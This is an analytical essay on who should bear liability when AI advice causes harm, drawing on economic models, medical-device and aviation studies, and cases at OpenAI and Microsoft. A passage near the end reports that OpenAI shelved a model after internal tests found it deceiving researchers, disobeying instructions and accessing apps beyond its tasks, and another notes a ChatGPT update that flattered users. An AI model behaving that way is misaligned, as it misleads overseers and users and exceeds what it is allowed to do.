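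Other people's fault can greatly reduce what a developer pays in California. Suppose a jury awards a patient $100,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $200,000 for pain and suffering, and puts 30% of the fault on the developer and 70% on the doctor. Under the state's usual rules for negligence, the patient can collect the full $100,000 from the developer, but only 30% of the $200,000. The developer would pay at most $160,000 and could ask the doctor to repay part of it. If the patient had used the chatbot without a doctor and been 70% at fault, the developer would owe $90,000.

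## Economic models of liability and a developer's spending on accuracy

In the California example, the doctor's share of the fault cut the developer's bill from $300,000 to at most $160,000, which seems to give the developer less reason to spend money on accuracy. Some economists argue that making users liable needn't have this effect, because doctors who have to pay for harm should be willing to pay more for a system that makes fewer mistakes, and the developer can earn that extra money by building one. The developer's incentive would then come from the price it can charge instead of from the courts.

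Economists have tested this argument with mathematical models, which show what assumptions it needs but not how real companies behave. The models deal mainly with liability rather than blame.

### When a liable user pays for accuracy

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, give the clearest version of the argument. Suppose a developer sells an AI that predicts whether a patient has a disease. The developer chooses the system's accuracy, *A*, the probability that a prediction is correct, and then sets a price. A doctor decides whether to buy the system and, after seeing its prediction, chooses how much effort to put into judging whether the patient would benefit from treatment. If the AI predicts the disease, the doctor treats the patient unless that effort shows treatment would be useless.

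This effort has a similar effect to checking the AI's answer, although it doesn't reveal whether the patient has the disease. A doctor who finds that treatment would be useless will withhold it, even if the AI has wrongly reported the disease.

Now suppose the law makes the doctor pay for all the harm. The most the doctor would pay for the system is the amount it saves:

price = *N* − *L* − *K*

Here, *N* is the expected cost of working without the AI, *L* is the expected loss from wrong decisions when using it, and *K* is the cost of the doctor's checking. The developer is the only seller, so it can charge this full amount. If it spends *C* on accuracy, its profit is:

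profit = *N* − (*L* + *K* + *C*)

The bracket contains all the costs of errors, checking and development, whoever bears them. The developer can't change *N*, so it earns the most by minimizing the total in the bracket. It will improve the system until the next improvement would cost more than it saves, which is also the best stopping point for society. The doctor bears the whole loss from a wrong decision, so the doctor also checks the right amount.

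If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, full user liability is the best rule in this model. Sharing the liability would be worse, because a doctor who paid for only half the harm would check the AI's advice too little.

### Users who overrate the AI

Obidzinski and Oytana then add automation bias by modeling users who overestimate the AI's accuracy. Let *B* be the accuracy the doctor believes the system has. Suppose *A* is 90% and *B* is 98%. The benefit of checking is proportional to the chance that the AI is wrong. That chance is 10%, but the doctor thinks it is 2%, so the doctor sees only a fifth of the benefit and checks too little.

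The effect on the developer depends on how quickly *B* rises when *A* rises. The developer pays for real improvements, but its customers pay for the improvements they perceive:

- **If *B* rises more slowly than *A*, the developer invests too little.** Suppose the developer raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, but users' estimate rises only from 98% to 98.5%. They will pay for a quarter of the real improvement.
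- **If *B* rises faster than *A*, the developer invests too much.** Suppose the same improvement raises users' estimate from 91% to 96%. They will pay for two and a half times the real improvement, so the developer may spend more on accuracy than it is worth.

Obidzinski and Oytana leave open whether underinvestment or overinvestment is more common. One reason to expect underinvestment is that users' estimates of accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If users believe a system is 98% accurate when it is really 90% accurate, their estimate can rise by only two points as the system improves to 100%, while its real accuracy rises by ten. People who think the AI never makes mistakes would pay nothing for a more accurate one. Developers may still overinvest for a while, for instance if publicity for a new version convinces people that it has improved more than it has.

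Making the developer share the liability can help but won't necessarily. The developer would then pay for actual errors rather than the ones users expect. If it was investing too much in accuracy, sharing the liability brings accuracy down towards the right level. Lower accuracy leads users to check more, but paying a smaller share of the damages leads them to check less. Checking improves only if the first effect is stronger.

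If the developer was investing too little in accuracy, sharing the liability gives it a direct reason to improve the system. But users check a better system less, and the developer now pays for some of the errors they miss. In some cases this discourages investment so much that accuracy falls further.

A lawmaker would therefore need to know how users' beliefs respond to real improvements, which Obidzinski and Oytana admit probably varies between systems. The size of users' misjudgement relative to the error rate also matters. Someone who thinks a 99% accurate system is 99.8% accurate is wrong by less than one percentage point, but underestimates the chance of an error by a factor of five.

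The developer has little reason to correct these beliefs if it is the only seller. With several sellers, a company might want to point out that its rivals' products are worse than customers believe, but Obidzinski and Oytana leave that possibility to future research.

### When users can't see what the developer spent

Even an unbiased user will pay for better accuracy only if they can tell that it has improved. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) assume that users can't tell, because they know how good the technology generally is but not how much a particular developer has spent on improving its own system.

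The two papers define accuracy differently. De Chiara and colleagues use the probability that the AI is reliable, which I will call *R* only in the formula below. A reliable AI is always right. An unreliable one is hallucinating, and its answer is no better than a coin toss, so it is right half the time. The probability of a correct answer is therefore:

*A* = (1 + *R*) / 2

A reliability of 0.8 means that 90% of answers are correct, and a reliability of 0.9 means that 95% are.

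The user chooses between a safe act, which brings no benefit and no harm, and a risky one. In a revised version of the paper, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) give the example of a doctor who can either prescribe an established medicine or operate.

Suppose the risky act brings a benefit of 10, but in 30% of cases it also does 100 of harm to someone else. The average harm is 30, so the act isn't worth the risk without advice. The user therefore acts only when the AI recommends it. Assume for now that checking the advice is too costly and that the user has no reputation at stake. The developer can raise reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 at a cost of 1 per decision. The table shows the effect of this improvement.

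| | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 95% |
| Harmless acts recommended, per 1,000 decisions | 630 | 665 |
| Harmful acts recommended, per 1,000 decisions | 30 | 15 |
| Average benefit per decision | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Average harm per decision | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Benefit minus harm | 3.6 | 5.3 |

The improvement is worth 1.7 per decision, of which 1.5 comes from less harm and 0.2 from the AI recommending more acts that turn out well. It costs only 1, so the developer ought to make it. Whether the developer will make it depends on who is liable and what the user can see.

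| Who pays for the harm | What the developer gains by improving the AI | Does it invest? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 1.5 less in damages | Yes |
| A user who can see the improvement | A price 1.7 higher | Yes |
| A user who can't see the improvement | Nothing | No |

The price doesn't rise in the last case because a sensible user would expect the developer to skip the improvement. If the user expected a reliability of 0.9 and paid 5.3, the developer could skip the improvement, save 1, and still collect 5.3. The user therefore pays only 3.6. The developer then can't recover the cost of the improvement, so it doesn't make the improvement, and society loses 0.7 per decision.

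De Chiara and colleagues prove this more generally. When users are liable and can't see the developer's investment, the developer invests nothing beyond the baseline. When they can see it, user liability leads to the best possible investment, as it does for the unbiased users in Obidzinski and Oytana's model. The two papers are therefore consistent, and the argument that user liability is harmless holds only if users can see how accurate the system is.

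Developer liability restores investment, but not quite to the ideal level. In the example, the developer considers the 1.5 it would save in damages and ignores the extra 0.2 that would go to the user. It would therefore turn down an improvement that cost 1.6 but was worth 1.7.

### What developer liability does to checking

The drawback of making the developer liable is that users have less reason to check. Suppose that checking an answer now costs 2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. With the other numbers unchanged, a liable user would check a recommendation to act when the AI's reliability is between about 0.35 and 0.83. Below that range, the AI is so unreliable that the user should ignore it and choose the safe act. Above it, hallucinations are too rare for checking to be worth the cost. Because liable users bear all the harm, they make the socially best choice at each level of reliability.

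Users who pay nothing for harm and have no reputation to lose act on every favourable recommendation without checking, however poor the AI is. The table compares the average gain per decision, after all costs, under the two rules at two starting levels of reliability. It assumes that the developer can raise reliability by 0.1 at a cost of 1 per decision, and that users can't see whether it has done so.

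| Starting reliability | User liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The user checks; gain of 1.3 | The developer doesn't sell the AI; no gain |
| 0.8 | The user checks; gain of 3.9 | The developer raises reliability to 0.9 and the user doesn't check; gain of 4.3 |

If the system's accuracy starts at 0.5, a liable developer can't make money. Even if it improved accuracy to 0.6, it would have to spend 7 per decision on damages and the improvement, while users would pay only 6.2. User liability is better here because it makes users check the system's advice, which turns a poor system into a useful one. If accuracy starts at 0.8, checking matters less, and developer liability is better because it leads the developer to improve the system.

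The best liability rule can therefore change as the technology improves. De Chiara and colleagues show that user liability can be best only when the AI is good enough to use but bad enough to need checking. Once the AI is so good that checking isn't worth the trouble, user liability achieves very little, because users don't check and the developer doesn't invest in accuracy.

Developer liability is also better for acts that are worth doing even without advice. Under either rule, users would follow a favourable recommendation without checking it, so the choice of rule can affect only the developer's behaviour.

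The model by De Chiara and colleagues has a rough equivalent of a moral crumple zone, because a user who causes harm can lose reputation even if the developer pays the damages. This kind of blame can be useful, because it gives users a reason to be careful when they aren't liable. But a user with a reputation to protect may check the output of an AI so poor that they should ignore it, because the developer would pay for any hallucination they missed.

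Blaming the user can also reduce the developer's investment in accuracy. Suppose checking is again too costly, the developer is liable, and causing harm would do the equivalent of 300 in damage to the user's reputation. The user would then refuse to follow the AI until its reliability reached about 0.85. If the developer starts at 0.7 and finds improvement worth paying for only up to 0.8, it won't invest at all, because nobody would use the improved system. This supports the warning by Lawton and colleagues that clinicians who fear blame may turn the machine off.

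### Making the developer liable only if the user checked

A compromise would make users liable unless they checked the advice, and the developer liable if they did. De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule also has problems, although it seems to give both sides a reason to be careful.

Users would check too much, because checking would now protect them from liability as well as from mistakes. In the example, they would keep checking until reliability reached about 0.88 instead of 0.83. Above 0.88 they would stop checking, so the developer would never be liable and would have no reason to improve the system further.

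Good checking by users can also make the developer less careful. If users catch 80% of hallucinations, raising reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 saves a liable developer only 0.3 in damages, compared with 1.5 if they catch none, so the developer wouldn't spend 1 on the improvement.

The rule also requires a court to know whether the user checked the advice, and preferably what they found. If the court can confirm only that a check took place, a user with no reputation at stake could check the advice, find it unreliable, follow it anyway, and still shift liability to the developer.

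The developer may control much of the evidence. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) argues that the best liability rule depends on what the available records can show, and that developers can design those records as well as the recommendations. For example, a log might record that a doctor dismissed a warning after four seconds but omit the sixty other warnings the system gave that doctor the same day.

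Chopard and Musy (2025), in *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, are more optimistic about a similar compromise. In their model, both the producer of a medical AI and the doctor who uses it can take care to prevent harm. They find that both take the right amount of care if the producer is strictly liable, meaning liable even if it was not careless, and the doctor is liable only if at fault. Economists usually explain this by saying that doctors take care to avoid liability, so the producer has to pay for the remaining harm and therefore has a reason to reduce it.

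This rule can avoid the excessive checking in De Chiara and colleagues' compromise, because a court can decide that a reasonable doctor wouldn't have checked. But the court has to know how much checking was reasonable. The mock-jury studies suggest this is difficult, since people judged the same radiologist differently when they heard the AI's error rate.

Chopard and Musy associate the arrangement with the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. They also find that making the doctor alone fully liable would work equally well. This matches Obidzinski and Oytana's result for users without bias, so the same objections probably apply if doctors overrate the AI or can't tell how good it is.

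### Can developers simply pass the cost on?

A common objection to developer liability is that the developer will raise its fees, so its customers will end up paying for the harm anyway. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this in an economic model of a developer that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. These might be travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions.

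If the law moves some of the firms' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to compensate, and everyone's profits and spending on safety stay the same. If the law instead creates new liability, errors cost more, which encourages spending on safety, but the business also becomes less profitable, which discourages that spending. Spending on safety rises overall if better safety could prevent most of the new costs, and may fall otherwise.

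The result about existing liability is convincing when customers know what they are buying. The firms in Tsoy's model negotiate their fees after the developer has chosen its level of safety, and the fees reflect that choice. This is like the case in the worked example where the user can see the improvement and the developer invests regardless of who is liable.

Passing on the cost has a different effect when the investment is hidden, because the developer can pass on only the damages that users expect. In the worked example, a user who expects a reliability of 0.9 would pay 5.3 if the user were liable and 6.8 if the developer were. The difference of 1.5 equals the expected damages. If the developer secretly leaves reliability at 0.8, it still receives 6.8, but its expected damages rise to 3 and it has to bear the extra 1.5 itself.

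The developer even earns more when it is liable, making a profit of 4.3 per decision compared with 3.6 when the user is liable, because liability makes its promise of a better system believable. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material its AI software produces.

The terms of use for the main chatbots try to avoid liability, even though accepting it is profitable in the model. Developers may expect lawsuits to be more expensive and less predictable than they are in the model, where courts make no mistakes and cost nothing. Customers may also pay too little attention to liability terms to reward a company that offers better ones. Either explanation would mean the model overstates how far the market can solve the problem by itself.

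Tsoy identifies another weakness in the argument that user liability is harmless. A developer that has to bargain with its customers may receive only part of what an improvement is worth to them. If it got half of the 1.7 in the worked example, it would earn 0.85 and wouldn't spend 1 on the improvement, even though the customer could see it. Having many customers can offset this, because the developer pays for an improvement once and every customer benefits. The model covers ordinary errors, such as a travel chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

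Minimum safety standards raise a similar issue. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied a developer of a general AI model and the specialist firms that adapt it. They found that a weak safety standard for the specialists alone could make the final product less safe than having no standard, because the developer can cut its own spending when it knows the specialists will have to make up the difference. Tsoy's model doesn't produce this effect, which Tsoy attributes to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The effect is therefore possible but not settled.

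### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Lawyers and economists often use a simpler principle, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. It puts liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. People who apply this principle to AI advice disagree about which party that is.

The argument for holding the user liable is that checking one answer, such as a legal citation, can take very little effort, while a developer can't test every question that users might ask. The user may also have information about the case that the AI lacks.

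The argument for holding the developer liable is that it can correct an error once for everyone. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot how often to take methotrexate, and each spends 30 seconds looking up the answer elsewhere. Together they spend more than 8,000 hours checking. The developer could test the chatbot's answers about the most dangerous drugs in far less time.

The answer also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose users check every answer and catch 80% of hallucinations. If one answer in five is a hallucination, they catch one about every six checks. If one in fifty is, catching one takes more than sixty checks. Users therefore have to check more answers for each error they catch as the AI improves, which also helps explain why the best rule can change over time.

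But De Chiara and colleagues assume that the developer's improvements get more expensive too, because reliability is harder to raise when it is already high. So we can conclude that users become a more expensive safeguard, but not that the developer will always become the cheaper one.

The principle works badly if it forces a choice between the user and the developer, because they often prevent different errors. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, the AI predicts whether the patient is ill, the doctor judges whether this patient would benefit from treatment, and neither can replace the other. If the law makes only the doctor liable, the developer's incentive to improve accuracy depends entirely on the price. Making only the developer liable gives the doctor less reason to consider the patient's circumstances.

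Brookings' *When medical robots fail* takes this view of software that warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. It argues that if a warning is wrong, the patient should ideally be able to sue both the doctor and the software company. It adds that the doctor might still bear most of the responsibility, but that holding the company liable too would encourage it to improve the software.

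De Chiara and colleagues' model gives this some support. When the user and developer share liability, giving the user more of it improves decisions about checking, while giving the developer more increases investment. The best division depends on which is more urgent. That could justify giving most of the liability to doctors who use a new and unreliable system, and moving more of it to the developer later.

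### How well the models fit today's chatbots

De Chiara and colleagues think it is realistic to assume that users can't see a developer's investment, because companies keep their training data and system designs secret. But customers don't need to know how a developer achieved an improvement if they can measure the result. Public benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI systems, let them measure some improvements. This brings the market closer to the case in which a liable user pays for accuracy.

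Benchmarks inform customers only about the things they measure. A hospital that wants to know how often a chatbot gets children's doses wrong learns little from an average score on medical exam questions. If customers pay for higher scores, a developer may concentrate on the tested questions and neglect the rest. Large customers can run their own tests before they buy, but a patient or a small law firm usually can't.

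Repeat business also puts pressure on developers, but De Chiara and colleagues leave it out because the user in their model buys the system only once. Real customers can cancel a subscription after a bad experience, so a developer might invest in accuracy that customers can't see in advance but will notice later.

How well this works depends on how quickly customers notice. In the worked example, following an AI with a reliability of 0.8 causes harm in 3% of decisions, compared with 1.5% for the improved version. A doctor who made 100 decisions would see about three harmful outcomes with the worse system and one or two with the better one, and could easily put the difference down to luck. A hospital that recorded thousands of decisions could tell the two systems apart. Some errors, such as a pattern of discrimination in loan decisions, may not show up even in that many records unless someone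 looks for them.

Both main models also assume that users can pay for all the harm they cause, but many can't. Suppose the user in the worked example has only 20 to lose, although the harm is 100. Even if this user could see the improvement from 0.8 to 0.9, it would save them only 0.3 in expected damages. With the extra benefit of 0.2, they would pay 0.5 more for the improvement, less than its cost of 1.

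An older model by Hay and Spier (2005), on which both papers draw, addresses this problem by making the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't. In the example, the developer would owe the other 80 each time the advice led to harm. The improvement would then save the developer 1.2 in damages, so it would invest even if the user couldn't see the difference.

The models mostly concern users who harm someone else, such as a doctor who harms a patient. When people follow bad advice about their own health, they suffer the harm themselves. De Chiara and colleagues point out that in this case, having no liability rule has the same effect as making the user liable. A patient who asks a chatbot about methotrexate already has a strong reason to check the answer, but cannot see whether the developer has invested in accuracy. A $100 cap on the developer's liability gives the patient no further reason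 to be careful and, if it is enforceable, removes most of the developer's reason to make the advice accurate.

In the models, the developer can also charge each user more for a more accurate system. But many people use chatbots for free, and others pay the same monthly fee whether they ask about recipes or medicines. A better answer about methotrexate might attract a few more subscribers, but the developer can't charge the patient extra for it. The argument that user liability is harmless therefore applies to a hospital that tests a diagnostic system, negotiates its price and can pay for mistakes, but it is much weaker for a patient using a free chatbot.

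## What developers have done when lawsuits, regulators or customers pressed them

In the economic models, when users bear the liability, a developer may or may not invest in accuracy, depending on what those users can see and pay for. The behavior of real companies might show which is more common.

To show that exposure to blame or liability changes a company's safety work, a study would need to track that work before and after the exposure changed. It would also need to compare the company with similar ones whose exposure stayed the same, to rule out other causes such as bad publicity or better technology. The studies that come closest concern medical devices and small aircraft. For AI advisers, the record is mostly announcements and their dates.

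### Limits on what doctors pay

Between 1985 and 2005, 25 American states changed their limits on damages for pain and suffering, which often make up a large part of a malpractice award. The economists Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, used these changes to study how doctors' liability affects the development of medical devices. In theory, fear of being sued could lead doctors to avoid promising but risky new devices, or to buy new devices that make a lawsuit less likely.

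Medical device patents fell by about 14% when a state had a limit in place, or roughly four patents a year in a typical state. The fall was large in surgery and orthopaedics, where about one doctor in five faces a claim each year, but too small to detect in dentistry and optics, where fewer than 3% do. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments didn't fall, so a general decline in invention in those states probably doesn't explain the result.

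This counts against the simple claim that developers face less pressure when users are blamed. Doctors with more to lose seem to have created a market for devices that protected them. Money may not have been their only concern, because insured doctors still lose time and reputation when a patient sues. Galasso and Luo cite an estimate that the average doctor spends about 11% of a forty-year career with an unresolved claim.

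But Galasso and Luo counted patents, which measure invention rather than safety. The fall in patenting was also clearest where a practising doctor was named as an inventor. Those doctors were partly developers themselves, unlike a loan officer who uses a bank's model.

Most of the limits also applied to injury claims in general, so they may have reduced what device makers had to pay as well as what doctors did. Galasso and Luo gave this possibility little weight because federal law protected makers of reviewed devices from state claims. But in a later paper, they say the extent of that protection was unclear until a Supreme Court ruling in 2008. If lower liability for makers caused some of the fall, that part would suggest that developers respond to their own liability, not to their users'.

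### When hospitals set the scanner wrongly

In October 2009, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. The hospital had changed the scanner's settings a year earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, eventually learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It concluded that the manufacturers, GE and Toshiba, had broken none of its rules, because the scanners were safe when used as specified.

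Manufacturers still worked on safety, even though the users had made the mistake and the regulator had cleared the manufacturers. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents for controlling or shielding against radiation with other patents for the same kinds of machine. After 2010, safety patenting was about 110% higher than the earlier relationship between the two groups would have predicted. Manufacturers added alerts, and some revived an old method of constructing images that needed much less radiation but was slower and gave poorer pictures.

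Galasso and Luo attribute this to demand from buyers. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation in two years, and hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. In a 2002 survey, only 9% of emergency doctors believed that CT scans raise a patient's lifetime risk of cancer. Nearly all the doctors in a 2012 survey knew of the risk from a head scan.

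Besides buyers, the FDA and Congress also pressed for change. The FDA wrote to the manufacturers' trade association suggesting improvements to the equipment, and Congress held a hearing. The study also measured patents and new products, not whether fewer patients received overdoses. Still, it is good evidence that a finding of user error doesn't always end the pressure on the maker. A hospital that reads about another hospital's mistake with a diagnostic AI could demand a system that makes the mistake harder to make, but a patient using a free chatbot has much less influence over the product.

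### Suing the maker or its supplier

Blaming users can leave some pressure on developers, but suing developers directly might add more. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced mass lawsuits over a type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered soon afterward.

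The companies kept doing research during the lawsuits, and more of it concerned safety. Among the problems reported with devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits, a smaller share involved injury or death. The number of reported injuries and deaths also fell. Galasso and Luo caution that they didn't know how often doctors used each device, or whether doctors avoided it for the sickest patients. Fewer reports could therefore mean less use rather than a safer product.

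Liability can also drive suppliers away. In the 1980s, the chemical company DuPont supplied a polymer to Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants. After Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, and other suppliers began to withdraw from the implant market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices, even with the jaw and breast implants that had caused the lawsuits excluded. Polymer patents showed no such fall. Congress exempted material suppliers in 1998, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

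A company that sells a general AI model to many industries is in a position like DuPont's. If medical advice accounts for little of its revenue but most of its lawsuits, the company may forbid medical use instead of making the advice more accurate. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen. They estimate that the missing implants cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. That estimate leaves out any benefit from fewer product failures, so it doesn't show that the suppliers' liability did more harm than good.

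Research on small aircraft is useful because it measures accidents. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) found that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying older planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Something similar could happen if liability made a well-tested medical AI so expensive that doctors used a general chatbot instead.

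In 1994, Congress freed manufacturers from liability for small aircraft once the planes were 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used that age limit to study what happened when owners could no longer sue the manufacturer. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a summary by one of the researchers on Marginal Revolution. Manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier, so the improvement must have come from pilots and owners taking more care. The result supports the economists' point that users check more when they bear the losses from an accident, but it can't show how the same rule affects the design of new products.

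### OpenAI's safeguards before and after the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI had started changing how ChatGPT treats people in distress before the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death became public. On August 4, 2025, it introduced reminders to take a break and said it was developing better tools for detecting distress (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* (2025), the announcement followed months of scrutiny and reports of users who had suffered delusions.

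According to The Peak's *OpenAI bolsters ChatGPT mental health safeguards*, OpenAI published a longer statement on August 26, hours after news of the lawsuit. In that statement, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and promised parental controls. A week later, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the controls would arrive within a month, and it introduced them in September. They let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive a notification if the system detects acute distress. In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults a similar option to name someone the company may alert (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

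OpenAI said "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to describe its plans sooner than intended. It also said the work was already underway and that it had begun building features for families earlier in the year. The August 4 announcement supports that account for break reminders and distress detection, but it doesn't mention parental controls. The lawsuit may have led OpenAI to introduce those controls sooner, or only to announce them sooner.

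A company may also have a legal reason to describe a change as already planned. Galasso and Luo explain in their study of device lawsuits that a redesign can become evidence that the original product was defective, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning during a case. OpenAI's account could still be true, but this makes it weak evidence about what prompted the changes.

ChatGPT's replies did improve. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

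| Subject of the conversation | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests, previous and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

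The figures for real use are the most relevant to the lawsuit, because they compare the new model with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 15, less than two weeks before the news. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had already replaced as the default, so part of that improvement came earlier. All the figures describe replies, not what happened to the people who received them. The Raine family also alleges that OpenAI "intentionally" weakened its safeguards before Adam's death, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. If so, some of OpenAI's later work may have restored protection it had removed.

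In November 2025, after making most of these changes, OpenAI argued in court that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm. A company can therefore improve its product while blaming a user. Still, OpenAI might have done more, or acted sooner, without that defence. The case was also widely known and involved a teenager talking directly to the company's product, so it is weak evidence of what a developer does when a junior doctor signs a wrong prescription.

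### Microsoft's promise to pay for copyright claims

Business customers worried that they might be sued for using text, images or code from Microsoft's Copilot AI assistants that infringed copyright. In September 2023, Microsoft voluntarily took on that risk, promising to defend paying commercial customers against such lawsuits and cover any judgment or settlement (Smith and Nowbar, 2023, *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*). That November, it extended the promise to business customers who used OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

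Smith and Nowbar, two senior Microsoft executives, acknowledged customers' concerns and wrote that if using Copilot created legal issues, "we should make this our problem rather than our customers' problem". In *Why Microsoft's Copilot Copyright Commitment may not mean much for customers (yet)*, the technology journalist Foley (2023) described the promise as an attempt to pre-empt obstacles that might keep customers from adopting Copilot.

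Microsoft's customers feared that they would have to pay if Copilot reproduced protected work, so the company offered to pay instead. This is the clearest example in the AI industry of users' liability putting pressure on a developer, as the economists' argument predicts. The promise also gives Microsoft a financial reason to prevent such copying. However, the company had already built filters for that purpose, and the announcement doesn't show that it improved them as a result.

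Customers are covered only if they use those filters and don't try to produce infringing material. This resembles the rule that makes a developer liable only if the user has checked the advice. But Microsoft can establish whether a filter was on much more easily than a court can establish how carefully a doctor read a recommendation.

Microsoft's promise to Copilot customers covers copyright claims but not harm from wrong answers. A hospital that missed a patient's allergy because Copilot left it out of a summary would get nothing. Copyright may have been an easier risk for Microsoft to accept because the company could reduce it with filters and customers' own actions added little to it. The harm from a wrong medical summary depends partly on what the doctor does with it, so a promise to pay could make doctors less careful. The customers worried about copyright were also businesses deciding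 whether to buy the product, while a nurse worried about being blamed for a chatbot's mistake usually doesn't make that decision.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

Developers sometimes hold back a product even when no court or customer forces them to. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

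OpenAI dropped a planned launch because its own staff had found failures in the model before any customer could be harmed. This suggests that developers don't act only when someone sues them. But OpenAI was already facing several lawsuits at the time, so liability may have played a part even though no one had sued over this model.

The faults were also hard to blame on a user. If a model deceives its user or opens an application without permission, the developer can't plausibly reply that the model only gave advice. But a model that follows every instruction and gets one dose in a thousand wrong might pass the same tests, and a doctor who accepted the wrong dose would look responsible.

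Competition for customers gives developers another reason to improve their products' answers. OpenAI said in its August 4 statement that people who find ChatGPT useful will want to keep subscribing. A lawyer who has to check every citation has a reason to switch to a product that invents fewer of them.

Customers don't always reward accuracy, though. Someone who wants to hear that their lawyer is wrong may prefer a chatbot that agrees, at least before the case is decided. In the same statement, OpenAI acknowledged that an update earlier in 2025 had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and that it sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what would help. The company withdrew the update, changed how it used feedback from users, and began improving how it measured whether answers were useful in the long term.

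### Harm that buyers don't notice

Reputation and competition work best when the people who choose a product learn about its failures and care about them. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2023) distinguishes safety features by how much buyers will pay for them and how well they protect a company from lawsuits. Companies may not build a feature that buyers won't pay much for and that offers little protection from lawsuits, even if it would prevent a lot of harm.

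The biased loan model is a likely example. The bank buys the model, and the applicants who are wrongly refused see only their own refusals, so they can't tell that there is a pattern. The bank may lose some profitable customers without noticing, and if an audit exposes the problem, it can blame the officers who signed the decisions. Unless the bank expects to pay for the discrimination, it has little reason to offer the developer more money for a fairer model.

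From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of medical device report many problems in summaries that it didn't publish, and it received 5.8 million reports this way. Galasso and Luo found that a company was more likely to face mass lawsuits over a device when there were more public reports of problems with it, but additional unpublished reports made no difference. Secrecy may not be the whole explanation. The FDA didn't allow companies to report deaths this way, so the unpublished reports may have described less serious problems.

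Harm from AI advice can go unnoticed even if no reports are hidden in a secret database. If a hospital records a wrong dose as a prescribing error without mentioning the system that recommended it, neither the developer nor other hospitals will learn that the system contributed. A doctor's decision to trust a recommendation may leave no record, and even the CT overdoses, which left a physical record in the scanners' settings, went undetected for a year.

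The case for liability is strongest when AI advice harms people who don't buy the product and everyone blames the user. It is weaker for faults that annoy paying customers or embarrass the company in its own tests, because developers already have reasons to fix those. But liability can't apply to hidden errors unless someone records the advice and traces the harm to it.

### How a study could test cause and effect

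The AI examples are weak evidence of cause and effect. At OpenAI, press coverage, lawsuits and new models all came within a few months of each other, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without the lawsuits. Microsoft made its promise in response to customers who feared liability, but that doesn't show whether its product became safer. The strongest support for the moral crumple zone argument would be a similar developer that did less about safety after its users took more of the blame, and none of these examples includes one.

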